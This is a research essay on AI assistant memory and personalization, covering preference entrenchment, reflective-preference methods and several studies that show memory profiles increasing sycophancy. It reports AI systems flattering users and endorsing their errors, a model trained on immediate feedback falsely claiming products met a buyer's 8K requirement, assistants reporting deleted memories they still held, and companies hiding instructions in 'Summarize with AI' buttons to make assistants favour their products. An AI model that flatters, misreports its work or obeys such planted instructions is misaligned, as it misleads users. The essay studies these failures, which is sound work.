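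Their model divides a person into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a long-run self, which looks ahead. Only the long-run self's preferences count as what the person actually wants. The user scrolls through a feed of posts or videos. After each item, with probability p, the impulsive self carries on to the next one without a thought; otherwise the long-run self decides whether to stay. The long-run self remains interested after each item with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once it has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to her and still cost W each, until the impulsive self lets go. Her expected benefit B and the expected number of items T are:

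B = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

If B would be negative, the long-run self stays away from the platform, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose, again for illustration, that v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. With p = 0, she looks at five items and gains 5. If the platform makes its content more compulsive and p rises to 0.8, she looks at nine items and gains only 1. If it had instead offered content that held her considered interest for longer, keeping p at 0 and raising q to 8/9, she would also have looked at nine items but gained 9. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits alone which of these has happened. If it keeps raising p, her visits get longer until p reaches 5/6, when she looks at ten items and gains nothing. If p rises any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only p varies, engagement is greatest at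 the point where the user gets no benefit.

The platform's owners in this model try to make users happy but fail because they take long visits as a sign of happiness. Kleinberg and colleagues still conclude that if more compulsive content is also more valuable, some of it leaves the user better off.

The model supports the claim that behaviour can mislead a well-meaning company, but it doesn't include entrenchment, because the user's tastes stay fixed. Formal models of addiction also let past consumption change what a person later enjoys. The company model, moreover, assumes that the company should serve the user's long-run self. Franklin and colleagues point out that observation alone can't justify this assumption. They cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that without some assumptions about values, nobody can work out from a person's behaviour both what she prefers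 and how rationally she pursues it.

### From a feed to a conversation

With an assistant, a short conversation may instead be the warning sign. A student who gets bare answers finishes sooner, which can be mistaken for efficient help. Hao and colleagues count fewer words from the user as an improvement, and for much everyday work they are surely right.

A conversation also lets users state their long-run preferences. On Kleinberg and colleagues' platform, the long-run self can only stay or leave, whereas the student can type on a calm Saturday that she wants hints from now on, even if she complains. Defenders of stated preferences can fairly claim this as a real advantage over a feed. But on Sunday she types that she wants the answer after all. Both messages come from the same account, and an assistant normally follows the later one.

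Other differences between feeds and assistants strengthen the worry. A feed chooses among items that already exist, while an assistant writes each reply for one person. A feed also shows many items at once, so a user can skip one and pick another. An assistant usually gives a single reply, so the student never sees the hint she might have preferred.

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that talking to an AI system over time shapes both what a person wants (the reward function, in machine learning terms) and how she perceives what she gets (the reward signal). If the student grows fond of her assistant, she may thank it for a reply she would have found unhelpful in October, and rate it more highly, even though she is learning no more statistics than before.

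### The commercial incentive

In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen also thinks that AI companies probably gather personal data partly to keep customers from leaving. Language models from different companies work in much the same way, so a customer can easily switch to a better one. An assistant that knows the customer's schedule, family and habits is harder to leave. Bogen thinks this motive applies even to companies that don't sell advertising. Companies that haven't gone public also need a great deal of money for computing power, which adds to the pressure to find new sources of revenue.

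The companies' actions in 2026 fit this account. In January, Google announced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini use data from a person's other Google services, and promised it would make the chatbot "more personal, proactive, and powerful". Joshi and Bogen write in *What AI “remembers” about you is privacy’s next frontier* that memory is becoming a big selling point across the industry. Anthropic's default setting for memory and OpenAI's published preference-adherence scores also fit the account.

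In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies in 14 industries had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The instructions told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. An entry that a company plants this way doesn't reflect even a momentary want of the user.

These facts show that companies compete on memory, but not that any of them tries to entrench what its users want in the moment. A company that hopes to keep the student as a customer for years has some reason to help her pass her exam. The incentive to compete on memory is better evidence that companies will leave the loop unexamined than that they are building it on purpose.

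### Bounds, expiry and limits on mirroring

Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of control. The law would forbid some kinds of personalization, such as adapting a model to produce incitement to genocide. Each company would set further limits, for instance on extreme political positions, and users would be free to personalize whatever remained. The student's case falls in this last tier, because Kirk and colleagues suggest giving users complete freedom over things like the style and reading level of answers, which pose few risks to others. The tiers mainly protect other people, whereas entrenchment harms the user herself.

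A ban on manipulation would not cover her case either, because nobody intends the loop to distort her preferences. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that a system can distort someone's preferences now and affect their behaviour only much later, and it proposes to prohibit AI systems that "purposefully and materially" distort preferences.

Limits on the profile itself would come closer to solving the problem. Joshi (2025), in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, wants users to be able to divide their memories by context, so that an assistant uses information about someone's health when she asks for health advice but never when she asks for help with work. The student could have her preference for direct answers apply to homework but not to revision. Ashton and Franklin would have a system show people the preferences it has inferred, so that someone who had watched a few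 musicals from the 1970s could say whether she really likes them. If she doesn't, the system would treat that viewing as an anomaly. They would also have the system ask for consent before showing anything likely to change a user's preferences, which assumes that it can predict the change.

Such controls have to work, but Bogen writes that in her team's tests some systems reported a memory as deleted and then, when questioned, indicated that they still had it. A reader who commented on her essay tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT and couldn't. Joshi repeatedly told ChatGPT to ask her questions one at a time, and it stored the preference several times but didn't reliably follow it. An assistant that doesn't follow stored preferences can hardly entrench them, so entrenchment becomes a greater concern as companies get better at making assistants follow them.

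Expiry seems to suit a want that belonged to one evening. The short-term vector in VARS already fades, and a designer could let long-term preferences fade too, only more slowly. In the case of the twenty requests, however, expiry would first delete the ones she made before the default could influence her. If the assistant forgot everything except the last ten, the record would have direct answers in nine of ten cases instead of 16 of 20. To help her, the default itself would have to lapse, so that the assistant went back to asking. Users with stable preferences would then have to repeat themselves.

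Limits on mirroring would leave the profile unchanged but restrict how an assistant may use it. Kirk and colleagues note that language models already tend to reflect the assumptions and opinions in a user's prompts, and they expect personalization to make this worse. They also point out that a model can adapt to someone's culture and still present a range of views. An assistant could therefore match its user's language and preferred length without tailoring which arguments it presents. For the student, it would keep replies as short as she likes but give a hint before each answer, so on the Sunday night before the deadline she would have to type one more line to get the number.

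## The case for personalizing to what users endorse on reflection

Expiry dates and limits on mirroring weaken a preference profile even when it is right about the user. If the student's assistant had noted in October that she wanted to be able to sit the exam without help, the note's expiry would have left her worse off. Defenders of a third view therefore want to keep personalization but have the profile hold the user's reflective preferences.

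The feedback loop that critics describe could then help her, since getting hints by default would give her practice at working from them. Switching personalization off wouldn't solve her problem, because an assistant that treats everyone alike still has to choose between a hint and an answer. Its developer has probably trained it on ratings that people gave straight after reading a reply, so it may also favour replies that please people in the moment.

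Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about their party host. A guest who has emptied the salad bowl may well want more salad, so the host should find out which foods are like the potato chips rather than stop refilling bowls altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could learn which of its content is like the chips from a small amount of data beyond its usual records of behaviour.

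### From "Do What I Mean" to regret

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to the 1960s, when the computer scientist Warren Teitelman argued that a computer should work out what a user had meant by a faulty instruction and correct it. He called this "Do What I Mean". Critics replied that his systems did what Teitelman would have meant, and the same objection could be made against any system that guesses what someone would want on reflection.

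By 2018, decision-support researchers had defined a good outcome as one that the chooser is, or would be, satisfied with in retrospect, after gaining the most relevant knowledge and experience. This is close to the definition of a reflective preference. Lyngs and colleagues found such definitions reasonable but too brief, and they explored the difficulties through a fictional meeting at a technology company that needs a metric to optimize. One executive wants to track what users do and occasionally ask them to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to be doing. A second wants to minimize regret by showing a user a timeline of her past activities and having her rate how closely each one matches what she would like her ideal self to do. A third objects that regret is an imperfect guide, since the user might have regretted the alternative even more. This executive would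 rather learn from similar users with more life experience, who for a student preparing for an exam might be people who have already taken it.

In 2018 a company would have had to build a special screen for such questions. An assistant can ask them in conversation and use an answer like "I got the marks, but I couldn't do it again."

Language models have also made considered preferences easier to apply to feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a model labels the values that posts express, and the user's weights for those values determine the order of the posts. In a preregistered experiment, people could tell a feed ranked by a single value from their usual Twitter/X feed, which shows that the ranking has a visible effect but not that it makes people better off. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes a model that interviews users before building a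 feed and raises refinements and edge cases they may have missed. In that study, 48% of participants preferred the interview-based feed to a baseline feed, 29% preferred the baseline, and 23% were neutral. The preference for the interview-based feed was strongest among participants who had at first left out what was specific or unusual about their tastes.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

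In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested this view's central claim more directly. They kept the method of personalization the same and changed only its target.

The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, people indicated whether they were inclined to read it now or save it for later, and rated on a 100-point scale how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to those 42 posts and were then recommended one of the remaining ten articles, which was the one with the highest predicted "actually want" rating, the one with the highest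 predicted "ideally want" rating, or a random one.

Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal preferences led to different articles. Of those shown the article chosen for their actual preferences, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those shown the article chosen for their ideal preferences. Everyone then had to read the recommended article and rate it on seven-point scales. People shown the ideal article enjoyed it less (3.52 against 4.02), but they felt better off afterward (3.91 against 3.20) and thought their time was better spent (4.26 against 3.87). They were also slightly more willing to use the service again. The model based on ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the one based on actual preferences was more likely to recommend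 a story about a paternity scandal.

In this experiment, reflection meant only answering a question that contained the word "ideally". Only the people in the first study did this. For those who received the recommendations, the models inferred ideals from patterns in other people's answers. The experiment also measured whether people felt better off straight after one article, when they may simply have felt virtuous. It does establish that a system can learn two different targets from the same behaviour, and that users notice the difference. The student's records may likewise contain signs of both targets, if she sometimes saves a long explanation that she has no time to read.

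### A dialogue that becomes a reward model

A news reader probably has some idea of what she would ideally read, but the student may never have asked herself when a hint is worth the trouble. If asked about her ideal, she could make up an answer on the spot. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Carter Blair, Kate Larson and Edith Law, describes a system that helps people form a preference before it tries to predict one.

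Suppose a user wants a software agent to behave respectfully. The system groups similar recorded examples of the agent's behaviour and shows her the most typical one from each group. She says whether the agent was respectful in each example and why. A language model uses her explanations to suggest which features she seems to be judging by, and proposes others she could consider. She says whether these features matter to her and why. If this changes her idea of respect, she judges the examples again. The system thus allows for a change of mind, which GATE, the interview method of Li, Tamkin and colleagues, does not reward.

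Once she says that her view is stable, the system looks for cases it can't yet predict. The language model reads the whole transcript along with a new example τ and estimates the probability p₁ that she would call the behaviour respectful and the probability p₀ that she would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is

U(τ) = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

U is 0.1 when the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, but 0.9 when they are 0.55 and 0.45, in which case it is better for the system to ask her. The system picks the example with the highest U, adds her explanation to the transcript, and repeats this until U falls below a threshold. The language model and the transcript then serve as her personal reward model, which gives an example 1 if p₁ is larger than p₀ and 0 otherwise. This reward model needs no training because the transcript contains all the information it needs about her.

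Blair and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5 on 30 people from the University of Waterloo. Twenty-one of them defined respectful behaviour for an agent that picks apples on a small grid where four agents each own an orchard. The other nine decided whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. The dialogue averaged about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. Afterwards each person labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers checked how well the reward model predicted labels it hadn't been given. They compared the system with a version that collected examples with explanations but left out the reflective dialogue.

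The dialogue raised accuracy, corrected for unequal numbers of respectful and disrespectful cases, from 59% to 68% for the orchards and from 53% to 65% for the car. The gain for the car is very uncertain because it comes from nine people (the 95% interval runs from 4 to 27 points). A small neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels did no better than 59% for the orchards but reached 79% for the car. Blair and colleagues conclude that their method is most useful when people disagree widely and have given few examples.

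Here the user herself reflects before the agent acts for her, by examining her reasons in response to suggestions. Some people in the orchard study changed their minds. Seven of the 21 participants went back and judged the examples again, and the time limit allowed only one repeat. Several said in interviews that the examples or the system's suggestions had broadened their idea of respect.

These changes of mind complicate the result because participants labelled the scenarios after the dialogue. A feature the system had just suggested could influence their labels, and only the reflective version had a record of that suggestion. Some of the nine-point gain could therefore come from predicting an opinion the system had helped to create. Lyngs and colleagues had already warned that the way a system asks influences what people say they want. A second round of labelling a month later would have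 shown whether the new definitions lasted.

### Feedback with the consequences in view

The student doesn't know in October how the exam will go, however carefully she thinks. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to supply that kind of knowledge by showing evaluators the likely consequences of an answer before they judge it.

In ordinary training on human feedback, an evaluator rates an answer as soon as the conversation ends. If the answer was advice about a purchase, its value depends on what happens afterwards, so the rating includes a prediction. The assistant can improve its rating by making the evaluator too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues define the user's utility as the total value of what follows the conversation:

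U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)

At each later time t, sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is what the user does, and r is how much she values the result. The factor γ gives less weight to results further in the future. An immediate rating estimates the expected value of U using the user's beliefs about the world, which the assistant has just influenced. A hindsight rating estimates it using a simulation that doesn't depend on the assistant's claims. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant can't raise its score by persuading the user to believe something false.

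Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the feedback. In each shopping scenario, only the assistant could see the full details of three products. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without a feature she needed scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid, so a customer who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8.

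When training used immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the customer's actual score fell below zero. One model claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer required, although neither did. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and the score rose. These assistants kept no user profiles, which supports the claim that learning from immediate reactions can do harm even without personalization.

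A study with 200 people gave similar results. Participants received a requirement, questioned a shopping assistant by choosing from set options, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant immediately and again after learning whether the product met the requirement. The two models scored almost the same at first, 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the other. In the second ratings, the model trained on immediate feedback scored 2.65 and the other scored 3.71. Their regret rates, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, were 64% for the model trained on immediate feedback and 23% for the other.

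Reflection here means judging an answer once its outcome is known. During training, a language model judged answers after a simulated purchase, and in the study, people judged them moments after learning a fact about the product. The researchers had assigned participants their requirements, such as 8K resolution, so participants could not conclude that they had never needed them. This form of hindsight corrects people's beliefs about an outcome but doesn't change what they want.

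For the student, the simulation would have to predict how a term of getting answers without explanations would affect her exam, which is much harder than checking a television's specifications. Liang and colleagues accept that their approach may be too simple for long, multi-stage processes. The method also changes the model for all users instead of building a profile of one user. But an assistant with memory could collect real hindsight from the student, for instance by asking after a mid-term test which of its earlier replies had helped.

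### Storing goals apart from requests

An assistant also has to apply what a user concludes on reflection in its later replies. *DimMem* (2026) presents a memory design for AI agents. Its prompt for extracting information from conversations puts preferences, habits, interests, values, long-term goals and abilities into a single category called "profile". Each entry is a self-contained sentence. "Prefers direct answers" and "wants to understand statistics" would both go in this category, and the category doesn't indicate which should take priority. If the assistant then searches for notes that resemble the question, it may retrieve the first and miss the second.

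*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents Memora, a test of long-term memory that separates a user's preferences, her activities and the goals she pursues over a long period. Activities change most often, while goals stay fairly stable and serve as reference points. In one kind of question, the assistant must check recorded activity against a goal, such as whether a user's expenses exceed her budget. The student's assistant could similarly compare her goal of learning statistics with the number of problems she had finished on her own that month.

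Storing goals separately doesn't require anyone to reflect on them. If the student made a resolution in a burst of enthusiasm on the first day of term, the software would treat it as a goal and protect it from revision more than her other wishes. Memora can't reveal this problem because its users are simulations built from ten professional personas, with goals that are designed to stay stable. Ziems and colleagues still consider it an open question how a system could tell a passing interest, such as a new hobby, from a lasting one. Separate storage does let an assistant notice when a request conflicts with a goal and ask the user about it.

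### What the student's assistant would ask and store

Blair and colleagues' dialogue could be adapted for the student. On a free Saturday in October, her assistant sorts her past questions into groups and shows her a typical one from each: a problem due the next morning, a topic from a lecture she missed, a practice exam question, and a request to check her working. For each, it asks whether she would now rather have had a hint or the answer, and why.

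She chooses the answer for the problem with the deadline and hints for the rest. The assistant says she seems to be deciding based on how much time she has, and asks whether it also matters if the topic will be in the exam. She hadn't thought of that, and on reflection she would still want the answer on a Sunday night, but would like to come back to exam topics later in the week.

The assistant then looks for a case it can't predict. For an exam topic with two hours before the deadline, it estimates a 0.52 probability that she wants a hint and a 0.48 probability that she wants the answer, so U is 0.96. It asks her, and she says she would take one hint and then the answer.

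The old memory read "User prefers direct answers without explanation". The new entry records her goal of passing the exam without help and a rule that the assistant should respond to requests with a hint first, unless she says she is short of time. It also includes a date after the mid-term test for asking her again, and a link to the conversation so that she can see where the rule came from and correct it.

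When she asks in November how to compute a confidence interval, the assistant first asks her what the standard error measures. When she types on a Sunday night that she just wants the answer, the assistant gives it to her and offers a similar problem on Tuesday. If she turns down the Tuesday problem four weeks in a row, it asks whether she still has the same goal. None of these methods settles the moral question of whether the assistant should ever withhold an answer she has clearly asked for.

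### Ten days with a video feed

This conversation would take the student about 15 minutes if it went like those in the Waterloo studies, and she might have forgotten it by December. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) spreads the reflection over everyday use instead. It presents a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. A user can write that she wants to see more science facts, or the extension can suggest a preference in response to what she does. If she dislikes a clip after watching several about video games, for example, a notification offers to create a preference for avoiding such clips.

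The extension turns each preference into a short list of the kinds of video that match it and compares upcoming videos with the list. When a match is uncertain, it asks the user about the video while she watches and revises the list based on her answer. It also sends her regular summaries of what she has been watching. If less than 6% of her feed over 48 hours matches something she wants more of, the extension searches for such videos and plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm recommends more. If that fails, it inserts the videos itself.

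Eight people used Compass for ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions. Seven others used a version that made them open a settings page to revise their preferences or steer the feed again. The Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, mostly without leaving the feed. The other group made one refinement in total, and one member forgot that the system existed. Videos matching users' "see more" preferences made up 49% of the feed with Compass and 20% without it. Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds.

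The difference in refinements is strong evidence, even from 15 people, that a settings page is a poor place for reflection. It counts against relying on custom instructions or a memory menu to keep a profile up to date. The trial is weaker evidence about whether people end up with what they would endorse. Compass filled the feed with videos that matched the users' preferences, so a higher share of matches mostly shows that the software works. Its users also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither difference was statistically significant. Many of the preferences were for topics like Beatles history or New York restaurants, which are interests more than considered aims.

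Barua and colleagues came closest of the researchers discussed here to testing reflective preferences with real users over time, but they studied a feed. None of these studies followed chat assistant users for weeks, and Ziems and colleagues write that the field lacks real-world benchmarks for personalization over such periods. Blair and colleagues' participants gave their final judgements within about an hour of their first, whereas the student would have to stand by what she said on a Saturday in October through a term of problem sets and an exam.

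## Does a remembered profile make an assistant agree more?

What the assistant tells the student when she wavers may affect whether she stands by her October decision. Suppose that in November she skips a study session that three classmates had rescheduled for her, tells them she was ill, and asks the assistant whether she did anything wrong. A stranger would probably say yes. If her profile makes the assistant more likely to take her side, she loses a chance to reconsider.

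Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish agreement sycophancy from perspective sycophancy. The first is excessive affirmation or flattery of the user, and the second is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint in how information is presented. As an example of the second, an assistant might describe a tax policy to a conservative in the terms a conservative would choose, without telling her she is right.

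### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues had 38 students from 11 American colleges use a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for anything they would normally ask a language model. Over about two weeks, each student sent an average of 90 queries on ten different days.

The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The forum had blamed the writer in all ten cases. ChatGPT rewrote the accounts so that any student could plausibly have sent them, and each ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" GPT-4o judged a reply sycophantic if nothing in it suggested that the user had done something wrong. On a sample of 300 replies, its verdict matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

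Each model answered without context, with a student's actual chats, and with a memory profile extracted from those chats. The first column below gives the share of sycophantic replies without context, and the others give the change in percentage points. The researchers estimated these changes with a regression that controlled for gender and politics and, for two of the models, how accurately the model had inferred the student's personality.

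| Model | No context | With the student's chats | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |

Without context, Gemini was the model most likely to tell people they were wrong, but with a profile it took their side about three times in four.

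Models that described a student's personality more accurately were not significantly more sycophantic towards that student, so the results don't support the idea that learning about the students caused the flattery. Some models also became more agreeable when their prompts included long synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about any user. The rise was 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini, so part of the real chats' effect may come from the length of the prompt.

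The profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, while the chats did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than what the profile contains, but they didn't measure its separate effect by testing it with an empty profile. They also had to build the profiles themselves, using a published method, because developers can't access the memory of commercial assistants through the usual programming interface. The 45 points therefore measure the combined effect of a profile built by the researchers and an instruction to use it.

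The students judged perspective sycophancy by rating, on a four-point scale, how closely a model's policy explanations reflected their own politics. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on topics such as immigration and taxes, once with a student's chats and once without. On average, the chats made no significant difference. The models had also tried to describe each student's political views. When the student called the description very accurate, the explanations moved a quarter to half a point closer to her views than when the model had inferred nothing. GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude's for 45%.

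Jain and colleagues didn't test perspective sycophancy with memory profiles. A profile that stated the user's politics would presumably have a similar effect to the model guessing them accurately. Claude's current memory leaves out politics unless the user opts in, so the model would have less information about the user's views to match.

### What the notes leave out

Suppose the student tells her assistant that a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The assistant corrects her, but the memory system then stores a note that records her understanding as she stated it and leaves out the correction.

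Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether such notes lead models into error. Their benchmark, MIST, starts from 598 science, medical and moral questions with accepted answers. For each one, a language model invented a misconception that would lead someone to a particular wrong answer. Two models then acted out a short conversation in which a user voiced the misconception to an assistant. Finally, the model under test answered the question in one of three ways: without context, after reading the whole conversation, or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from it. The researchers measured

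sycophancy = P(user's wrong answer | correct answer without context)

which is the share of questions the model got right on its own but then got wrong in the way the user had.

On the moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% with the full conversation, 41.2% with notes from Mem0, 34.3% with notes from MemOS and 18.1% with notes from Zep. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

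Bensal and colleagues trace most of the increase to how the memory systems extract notes from conversations. Mem0 draws its notes mainly from what the user says, so its rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). Zep keeps more of what the assistant says, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant objected. When the user accepted the criticism, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

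Presenting text as a memory has its own effect, though. With a plain prompt, the rate on moral questions was 12.6% for the full conversation and 27.7% for the extracted notes. It was 21.4% when the researchers presented the full conversation as a list of memories. A model may treat a "memory" as something it is supposed to act on.

The moral results can also be read more charitably, because a model may treat a note about the norms its user lives by as a request to apply them. Bensal and colleagues weakened this explanation by using dilemmas where people largely agree on the right action. But in every case the notes came from a conversation about the same question the model was then asked, which will be uncommon in ordinary use.

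They then tried to fix Mem0. A warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions cut its rate on the moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%. Replacing the notes with a prose summary of what both the user and the assistant had said cut it to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as a user's history grew. Still, the result shows that a system can remember a user and agree with her less often than models using these products did.

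### Any profile, or the right one

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with no personal information, with a profile, with passages retrieved from invented past conversations, and with both a profile and passages. Each profile listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and a preference. Extraction can't explain the results because the profiles contained no corrections that it could have dropped.

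A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on how well it resisted sycophancy. GPT-5.4 scored 76.2 without personal information, 72.9 with retrieved passages, 10.3 with a profile and 20.5 with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 55.1 to 0.9 with a profile. In a statistical model of the judge's original five-point ratings, a profile lowered the rating by 2.08 points and retrieved passages lowered it by 0.56. Together they lowered it by slightly less than the sum of the two.

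Wang and colleagues then took 1,000 queries that had drawn sycophantic replies and tested each under 20 personalization conditions. For 57.8% of the queries, at least three-quarters of the personas led to sycophantic replies. For only 5.5%, a quarter of the personas or fewer did, and the rest fell in between. So a question that draws sycophancy for one user will usually draw it for most others.

Almost any profile can be enough to make a model take a side, but the stored preference usually determines which side. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the replies switched sides too.

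The judge compared each personalized reply with a generic one and marked it down for moving towards the user's preferences. Some of that movement could be ordinary tailoring, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that whether it does harm depends on the task. Their test of what advice leaves out is easier to interpret. They collected possible answers to 100 open questions and marked which would be useful to each of 50 personas. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful options without a profile and 34.2% with one. Users can't come to prefer an option they don't see, even if the assistant is honest about the options it mentions.

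Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as a fault only when a claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They wrote 3,298 messages to elicit such agreement, each for a particular invented persona. Fourteen models answered the messages under 13 conditions that varied the profile and the earlier conversation.

A profile matching the user's persona, placed directly before the message, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A profile of somebody else changed it little. Long conversations that revealed a persona raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points even without a profile, and even when the conversation belonged to a different persona. Length alone doesn't explain this increase, because long conversations about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. Bhattacharjee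 and colleagues conclude that a matching identity and a more general social context both add to agreement.

The profile also had less effect when it was further from the message. With about 32,000 tokens of technical conversation between them, the total rise was 2.42 points. All 14 models agreed more when a matching profile came directly before the message, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

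### Where the studies disagree

The rises of 7 and 45 points differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Jain and colleagues used only cases where the user was at fault and counted every reply that didn't hint at that fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues averaged over 14 models, including some that almost never agreed inappropriately under any condition. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an assistant flatters its users in daily life.

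The studies conflict more sharply on whether it matters whose profile the assistant is given. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that another persona's profile had little effect, while Wang and colleagues found that most of their queries drew sycophantic replies under most personas. Their different measures probably explain much of this conflict. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured whether the model endorsed one fixed claim written with a particular person in mind, and a model has little reason to endorse that claim when given someone else's profile. Wang and colleagues measured whether the reply leaned towards the user's preferences, so the direction that counted as sycophantic could change with the profile.

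That explanation doesn't apply to Jain and colleagues' results. Their ten conflicts were not tailored to the students in the study, so a student's profile usually had little to do with the conflict, yet the profiles had large effects on three models. The most likely reason is the instruction to personalize. If so, a company could reduce agreement considerably by rewording a prompt, without deleting anything from users' profiles.

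The evidence on irrelevant text is also mixed. Such text made three of Jain and colleagues' models more agreeable, while technical conversations made Bhattacharjee and colleagues' models slightly less agreeable on average. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) supports the view that personal content matters. In debates, personal information made models more open to the user's opinions. Demographic details alone were enough to do this in the one model tested for it, but neutral text had no significant effect on that model. Models were also more open to personas who seemed to prefer validation.

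Still, a short profile usually increases agreement more than the raw conversations do in these experiments, with Llama 4 Scout as the clearest exception. This matters because commercial assistants increasingly work from summaries. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in Jain and colleagues' test, but that is little reassurance because the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were both susceptible in other tests.

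Telling a model to be careful helps only partly. Wang and colleagues had models first consider whether they needed the personal information. With a profile and retrieved passages, this raised GPT-5.4-mini's resistance score from 20.3 to 48.0, still far below the 99.5 it scored without any personal information.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

None of these experiments used the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The closest thing to evidence from one of those products is OpenAI's explanation of a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

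OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and didn't mention memory. As part of the remedy, OpenAI promised more personalization features so that users could change behaviour they disliked.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. It lists better use of memory, user feedback and fresher data among changes that had each looked beneficial but may have tipped the model towards sycophancy together. It also reports that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but adds that "we don’t have evidence that it broadly increases it". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), who was already suspicious of ChatGPT's new memory, read this as a sign that memory may have played a part, though not as proof that it caused the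 problem.

His reading seems right. OpenAI doesn't describe the cases it had seen or how widely it had looked, and it admits it had no test tracking sycophancy before the launch, so we can infer little about the size of the effect from its lack of evidence.

OpenAI's explanation puts more weight on a new training signal based on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can favour agreeable replies, and the company believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreement in three public datasets of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often when the user's claim deserved agreement.

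However, training can strengthen a weak signal. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that rewarded values such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The trained models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the judge rewarded the opposite of each value. An assistant can learn to agree too readily before it has stored anything about its user, so switching memory off wouldn't fix the problem.

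### Agreement and entrenchment

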